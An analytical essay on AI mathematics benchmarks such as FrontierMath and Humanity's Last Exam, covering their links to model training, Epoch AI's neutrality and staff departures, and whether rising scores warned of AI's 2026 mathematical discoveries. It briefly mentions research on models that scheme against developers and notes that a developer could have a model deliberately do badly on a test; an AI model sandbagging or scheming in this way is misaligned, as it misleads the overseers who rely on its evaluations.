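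Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, helped create a different test and now sells data for scoring better on it. The company says it keeps this data separate from the test questions, so customers are buying similar tasks, and their models may become better at freelance work as well as at the test. The catalog lists nothing named after Humanity's Last Exam, but Scale AI describes it as a preview of a larger range. The catalog shows that Scale AI sees a market for this kind of data, but not that anyone has bought it for the exam.

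Developers' accounts of how they use benchmarks in general are easier to find. In Epoch AI's review, Shah said that Google DeepMind uses the method behind the capability index to understand its unreleased models, and that the results inform a wide variety of decisions. DeepMind had paid for the research and helped write the paper. Shah did not specify the decisions, which could include safety measures as well as training choices. But his account confirms that developers want measurements of unfinished or unreleased models, which Epoch AI can't provide by testing public models.

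AI agents can now run much of the trial and error in model training. NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills* describes agents that propose a change to a model's training, run the experiment and keep the change if a chosen measure improves. In one demonstration, OpenAI's coding agent Codex built a visual counting task and trained a small model on it, raising the model's accuracy from 25.0% to 96.9%. The model practiced on the same kind of task that NVIDIA used to score it, so the result shows how quickly training can improve a narrow skill, but not how much a separate test would help. Still, agents that run experiments day and night need tests that work without human graders, as both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam do.

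### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

In 2025 Besiroglu and three other employees left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, Besiroglu said the company aimed "to fully automate work", starting with software development. His colleagues at Mechanize included Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, also formerly of Epoch AI. Mechanize says in a job advertisement, *Senior Software Engineer*, that it sells to the leading AI labs. Anthropic was reportedly one of its customers, according to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025).

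A training environment is very similar to a benchmark. Mechanize might ask a model to fix a bug in a piece of software, then have a program grade the repair. A benchmark would record that grade in a table of results, while a training environment uses it as a reward that makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high grade. Much of the work is the same, because someone has to invent a hard task, write a reliable grader and prevent shortcuts. FrontierMath gave Epoch AI's staff practice in all of this.

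Nat Friedman paid for the FrontierMath pilot, and Welcome to the Jungle's *Software Engineer, Mechanize* lists him among Mechanize's investors.

In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported that Google was in talks to license some of Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff. By then Mechanize was also developing benchmarks and grading systems. On September 12, the Chinese technology site IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Google had completed the deal. According to his LinkedIn profile, Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August.

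Critics can fairly take this as evidence that people who build hard tests acquire skills that developers want for training, but it doesn't show that FrontierMath itself improved any model. Mechanize's known products are for programming and office work. Several competitors with no connection to Epoch AI sell similar ones, so developers could have bought environments from them if Besiroglu had stayed at Epoch AI.

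One departure also does not show what Epoch AI stands for. Another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, a safety organization that studies whether AI models scheme against their developers and users. Epoch AI mentions both companies in describing itself and says that creating new organizations is not its purpose. It considers such departures natural because its staff hold very different beliefs about AI. It also says it may make deals, at a fair price, with departing staff who want to earn money from work they did there.

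### Epoch AI's neutrality

Epoch AI's policy allows projects that speed up or slow down AI, as long as their main purpose is public understanding. For benchmarks, Sevilla wrote that the main criterion is whether a test will help the public understand where AI is going.

This weakens one LessWrong critic's complaint that Epoch AI had appeared to focus on risk and had betrayed contributors who hoped to reduce the danger from AI. Epoch AI had presented FrontierMath as a mathematics benchmark, not a safety project, so anyone who expected it to avoid accelerating AI at all was relying on its funders' reputation or their own assumptions. But Sevilla published the fullest statement of the policy only in June 2025, after the contributors to the first three tiers had done most of their work. They had less reason than later contributors to know that Epoch AI took no position on whether AI progress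 was good.

The Center for AI Safety can't defend Humanity's Last Exam in the same way, given its director's earlier advice to avoid advancing general capabilities.

Under its policy, Epoch AI also judges work only by its own purpose, though a client may have a different one. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* lists benchmark development as a paid service, with FrontierMath as an example. If a developer ordered a test mainly to choose between its training methods, Epoch AI could still accept the work as long as Epoch AI's own main aim was to inform the public. The policy sets no limit on acceleration, and an organization that is neutral on AI progress has no obvious reason to set one. Epoch AI does not seem to have published any estimate of how much FrontierMath helped OpenAI.

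## Did the tests warn anyone in time?

In November 2023 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, asked researchers to propose benchmarks for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. It hoped the results would bring people's views closer together, with high scores making skeptics take extreme risks more seriously and low scores reassuring people who thought those risks were close. In early 2025 it put out a second call, for tests of abilities relevant to global catastrophes.

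FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam consist of closed questions instead of long tasks, so neither is quite what the grantmaker described. Defenders of both tests still make a similar case, that the public can learn from hard measurements what is coming. The scores give early warning only if they rise before the capability arrives, people other than the developers notice, and someone can make a different decision as a result.

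### How quickly the scores rose

The table lists some of the scores since the two tests came out. Test settings differ between entries, so the table shows the general rise better than the exact gains.

| Date | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to February 2025 | Under 2% | Not yet released | 8.0% (o1); 13.4% (o3-mini, text only); 26.6% (Deep Research, with tools) |
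| April to July 2025 | 10% (o3) | 6% (o4-mini) | 25.4% (Grok 4); 44.4% (Grok 4 Heavy, with tools) |
| Late 2025 | 38% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 19% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 40.4% (Gemini 3 Pro, text only) |
| January to March 2026 | 50% (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 46.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro); 58.7% (GPT-5.4 Pro, with tools) |
| June 2026 (FrontierMath corrected) | 87% (Claude Fable 5) | 88% (Claude Fable 5) | – |
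| September to October 2026 | – | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | 61.4% (Claude Opus 5.5); 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1, with tools) |

When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, models had solved only three of its problems, using assumptions that were correct but not properly justified, according to the Chinese technology site 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated fourteen months later, in September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

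Humanity's Last Exam has risen more steadily and still separates the leading models, perhaps partly because faulty questions hold its scores down.

Corrections to the answer key explain some of the jump in FrontierMath scores between March and June 2026, but Anthropic's scores still rose abruptly. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on Tier 4 as recently as early 2026, so anyone who followed only Anthropic's scores saw them rise to 88% in less than half a year.

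In October 2025, Epoch AI looked for an earlier signal in the same problems by counting how many a model solved at least once in many attempts, on the theory that later models would solve those problems reliably. GPT-5 solved 29% of Tiers 1–3 in a typical single run, 39% in at least one of four runs and 46% in at least one of 32. Epoch AI then picked ten problems that no run had solved, and GPT-5 failed all of them in a hundred more attempts at each. Across all runs, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch AI guessed that this share would stay below 70% even if every run were repeated indefinitely.

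This was a useful signal for Tiers 1–3. Over the next five months, the best single run rose from 29% to 50%, mostly within the range suggested by the 57% figure. The signal was less useful for Tier 4, where models had solved 17 of the 48 problems at least once as of January 2026, but by March GPT-5.4 Pro alone had solved 18.

Epoch AI also concluded that about 20% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 were out of reach for the models of 2025, after allowing for errors in 10%. Its audit later found errors in 43%. That would leave about 166 sound problems among the 290 private ones, and models had already solved 165 problems at least once. Some of those 165 were probably faulty problems whose meaning a model had guessed correctly, so the match is partly a coincidence. But far fewer sound problems may have been out of reach than Epoch AI reported, and such an error is especially harmful in a warning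 because it makes the danger look further away.

### How much notice did mathematicians get?

The timing can be checked in mathematics, where AI systems began to make real discoveries in 2026. By January they had solved several problems left open by the mathematician Paul Erdős, although until then most of AI's help with his problems had been finding old solutions in the literature. On May 20, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved his unit distance conjecture. The problem is to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart, and the model found a better arrangement than the one Erdős had believed was essentially the best. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* quotes the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers as saying that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to the same standard.

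*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists more results from the summer: a July counterexample to the three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, which a mathematician credited to Claude Fable 5, and ten results from OpenAI on August 1. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model.

The amount of notice depends on which score counts as the warning and which discovery counts as the event.

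| Possible warning | Before the unit distance result (May 20, 2026) | Before the 722 manuscripts (October 6, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces 25% for o3 (December 2024) | 17 months | 21 months |
| Models have solved 57% of Tiers 1–3 at least once (October 2025) | 7 months | 12 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro reaches 31% on Tier 4 (January 2026) | 4 months | 8 months |
| Fable 5 reaches 88% on Tier 4 (June 2026) | 3 weeks too late | 4 months |
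| Tier 4 is saturated (September 2026) | Almost 4 months too late | 3 weeks |

The first row is generous, because nobody could have predicted the date of the first major AI discovery from a score of 25%, especially when the released model scored much lower. The third row is better supported, because Epoch AI said publicly what it thought the scores meant. When it launched its collection of unsolved problems on January 27, 2026, it wrote that AI systems would probably soon solve problems that no human had solved. Epoch AI also had other evidence, including the first Erdős solutions, so its forecast did not rest on FrontierMath alone. An attentive reader probably had between four and seven months' notice of the unit distance result.

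The capability may also have existed before OpenAI announced its new model's unit distance result. The Intrinsic Perspective reports that a mathematician got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already public, to reproduce it. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi relayed claims that two released models had proved one of August's ten results in ordinary chats, and concluded that often the only obstacle had been that nobody had asked.

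These reproductions are weaker evidence than they look, because knowing that a famous conjecture is false is a large hint. But if the reproductions are sound, FrontierMath gave less warning of the ability itself than of the headlines about it. Epoch AI was using GPT-5.5 to look for errors in FrontierMath by May 11, so the warning was at least nine days shorter, and the difference would be larger if even older models could have found the result.

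The test results also came before a slower change in ordinary mathematical work. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Authors may have become more willing to admit using AI, which would exaggerate the increase. Still, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% three months before April, when few authors reported any help.

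No comparable event exists for Humanity's Last Exam. It measures whether a model can answer experts' closed questions, and a model that scores 60% already has that ability. The exam could give early warning of later developments, such as AI systems doing scientific research, but Phan and colleagues cautioned that a high score alone would not show this.

### What forecasters expected

Among outsiders, forecasters used FrontierMath most explicitly. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey that ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and asked 421 people to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. On a related Metaculus question, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, 22 forecasters predicted 42.4%.

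This was close to the 38%, give or take about three points, that Gemini 3 Pro scored in Epoch AI's run late that year. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* judged that the survey's combined forecast was about right on benchmarks in general.

However, forecasters who relied on OpenAI's announcement may have come close because they overestimated the starting point and underestimated the progress that followed. Anyone who started from o3's announced 25% and expected 42% was predicting a gain of 17 points. In Epoch AI's own runs, the starting point was about 10%, so the gain to 38% was 28 points.

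A play-money market on Tier 4 also looks accurate, but it is weaker evidence. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* gave a 61% chance that the best score at the end of 2025 would be between 10% and 20%, and the record was 19%. It gave only a 1% chance to a score below 10%, which suggests that traders already knew GPT-5 Pro had reached 13% that October.

When Phan and colleagues released Humanity's Last Exam, they thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Grok 4 Heavy passed 50% in July 2025, but only with tools and only on the questions without images. The best announced scores without tools were still below 50% in February 2026.

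Longer-range forecasts were much less accurate. The mathematician Terence Tao, who saw some of the first FrontierMath problems in 2024, thought AI might not solve the hardest for several years. Epoch AI once wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of Tier 4 for decades, as 量子位 pointed out when AI solved the last one.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) surveyed a large panel of experts for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and only 23% expected models to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Less than a year after those results appeared, FrontierMath's Tier 4 was saturated and Fable 5 had scored 87% on the other tiers. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution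 to the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

Even if that proof is right, it doesn't refute a 60% forecast for 2040. The saturation forecast is a clearer miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that subject experts and people with outstanding forecasting records had both already underestimated progress on three earlier tests, including MATH and MMLU. The experts knew the public scores, but most did not expect them to keep rising as fast.

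One reason may be that people disagree about what a score means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that survey respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher FrontierMath scores. But it noted that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is far away, because they don't believe benchmarks measure progress toward it. It called this a crucial difference between the forecaster Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Mechanize. A higher score on FrontierMath can't settle that argument, since both sides expected one. The grantmaker's 2023 hope depended on finding a test whose results would persuade both sides.

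### Readers outside the field

The first International AI Safety Report, which about a hundred experts wrote for governments, appeared in January 2025. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a late note because OpenAI had announced o3 after the report was written. He wrote that o3's results on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science could have profound implications for AI risk. FrontierMath was one of several tests in OpenAI's announcement, so it is unclear from the note how much its score contributed to this warning. The warning came within weeks of the announcement, but it relied on OpenAI's own scores, before any outsider could check the one for FrontierMath.

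Our World in Data, a widely used public statistics site, has carried Epoch AI's results since early 2026 in *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). The short description there calls all 300 problems research-level, although the easiest are closer to undergraduate work. A reader who took that literally would have become alarmed too early when a model scored 25%.

By October 2026, mathematics had become a common way to explain AI progress to people who don't follow the field. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* called it the easiest way to understand how far AI had advanced and how badly people had underestimated it. The article begins with a school arithmetic test on which, five years earlier, OpenAI's model scored 55% and a group of children scored 60%. This supports the defenders' view that test scores help the public, but the article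 appeared after the discoveries, too late to warn readers about them.

The AI Futures Project's review found that its forecasters were about right on benchmark scores for 2025 but overestimated how much the public would care about AI. This result is less encouraging for the defenders, because it suggests that another accurate score would not have added much.

According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, more than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter criticizing the AI industry's rush to solve mathematical problems, but only after OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes result. An advisory group of mathematicians on AI also formed that September. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write FrontierMath and knew its purpose, so the profession had the information earlier but may not have had a reason to act on a percentage score.

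### Which decisions depend on a score?

The leading developers publish rules for when a model needs stronger safeguards: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They set thresholds by what a model could help someone do, such as make a biological weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack or automate AI research. None of the three appears to tie a threshold to FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

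The developers use more specific tests to judge those dangers. Cybench consists of tasks from hacking competitions. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the Center for AI Safety helped create, covers practical problems in virus laboratories. For AI research, developers and outside evaluators have used RE-Bench, in which models and human experts work on the same engineering problems. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) called RE-Bench one of the best indicators of whether AI will speed up AI research, and reported that o4-mini, given a total of 32 hours, had already beaten the median human expert.

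These tests are more informative about danger than FrontierMath is, but they also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. Astra scored 39% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities.

Governments haven't tied rules to FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam either. The European Union's AI Act and California's 2025 law on frontier AI identify the most powerful models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. A government can learn that amount without choosing a test, and a developer can't lower it by having its model deliberately do badly on one.

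Defenders can reply that a warning can be useful without triggering a rule. A student choosing a career, a foundation dividing its budget and a legislator deciding how urgent a bill is all need a rough idea of how fast AI is improving. A general test may serve them better than a virology test whose questions and results are partly secret. This argument is reasonable but hard to check, because few people record which test score changed their mind.

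Mathematics scores can also mislead people about a model's other abilities. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that Anthropic's models did better at software engineering than their general ability would suggest, and worse at mathematics. Someone who judged Anthropic's models by their Tier 4 scores early that year would have underestimated their programming ability, which matters more than mathematics for cyberattacks and for automating AI research.

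A developer made the clearest decision that anyone has linked to saturated mathematics tests. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI expanded its evaluations on research problems after its existing mathematics benchmarks saturated. Those evaluations produced the October manuscripts. OpenAI used its test results to decide where to look for discoveries next, but no outsider is known to have used them to prepare.

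### Can a test made of discoveries still warn?

Epoch AI moved in the same direction, expanding its Open Problems collection from 14 problems in January 2026 to 50 by the end of July. Solving these problems would answer the objection that a high score only shows skill at exam questions. But the first solution would itself be the event that people wanted advance warning of.

In January, Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on the pilot. Both could generally solve easier versions with known answers, but they made little progress on the real problems and sometimes stopped after identifying a problem as unsolved. The pilot alone gave little reason to expect the unit distance result four months later. FrontierMath was the better guide, since GPT-5.2 Pro had just set a record on its Tier 4 problems.

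Open Problems can give some warning because Epoch AI sorts its problems into four levels, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". A solution to a breakthrough problem should be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics. If AI systems solve several problems at one level, people can reasonably start to expect solutions at the next level up.

The levels were soon in use. In August 2026, a team working with AI found the degree-23 polynomial that Epoch AI had listed in January as a potential "major advance". One team member said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning, so Epoch AI at first credited the humans. A day later, it marked another problem, building a Hadamard matrix of order 668, as provisionally solved by AI after an Anthropic researcher credited Claude and three people. Such a matrix is a grid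 of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. In September, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for solutions in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone.

Epoch AI said the collection recorded in advance how interesting each problem was, so that nobody could dismiss a solution afterwards. It has not fully kept to that. In March it removed a problem that had an AI-generated solution, because it had decided that no solution to the problem would be worth publishing on its own. In July it removed another for not being notable enough. These may have been sensible corrections, but neither reason was among the five caveats about AI solutions that it published at the start.

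Failures on Open Problems are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution its programs could accept, for instance because the required object does not exist.

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released on September 1, 2026, avoids this problem by accepting either a proof or a disproof. Adamczewski and Bloom designed it partly in response to a lecture by Tao, who had complained that companies announce only their successes. Without the number of problems attempted, nobody can tell whether ten solutions came from twenty attempts or ten thousand. Tao also noted that companies often don't disclose the cost, the amount of human help or how much of a solution was already in the literature. Epoch AI gives every model the same 68 problems, one attempt at each, $300 and 72 hours.

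GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved five problems at least once, at a computing cost of over $220,000. It solved one problem in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271 each time. It never solved the others, despite 172 attempts spread across most of them.

A test made of discoveries can show that discoveries are about to become common, though it can't give notice of the first one. For example, the cost of a solution might fall from $1,000 to $50, or a model might start to succeed every time instead of once in three attempts. A list of announced discoveries can't provide this information.

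Even so, the first results from FrontierMath Erdős understated what AI could do. On September 1, Epoch AI concluded that AI breakthroughs of this kind were "real but still fairly uncommon", at least for a model with $300 per problem that also had to write its proof in Lean. Five weeks later, OpenAI released its manuscripts. By October 29, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from that release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

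The requirement to use Lean probably lowered the score. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite. A model might make a discovery and then run out of money while translating it into Lean.

The larger cause may be that Epoch AI could not test OpenAI's internal model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI said in September that the model had resolved more than 100 open problems, but did not say which. Outsiders could not run the model or read the proofs until October. OpenAI then disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of results. That is roughly one family for every eleven problems, although a family can contain several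 results and OpenAI chose what to publish.

Some of the manuscripts will not pass review. OpenAI withdrew three the day after the release because of a sign error and revised fourteen more, and a computer had checked only about 42% of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The Erdős solutions that come with valid Lean proofs are more reliable.

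When a test consists of unsolved problems, whoever runs it first is the first to learn of any discovery. The unit distance result came out of such a test. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes OpenAI as saying it had been evaluating a new model on a collection of Erdős problems. An outside group can give the public similarly early notice only if it can test a model before its release and is free to publish the result. Epoch AI had that access for Astra, but the October manuscripts came from a model that OpenAI had neither released nor named.
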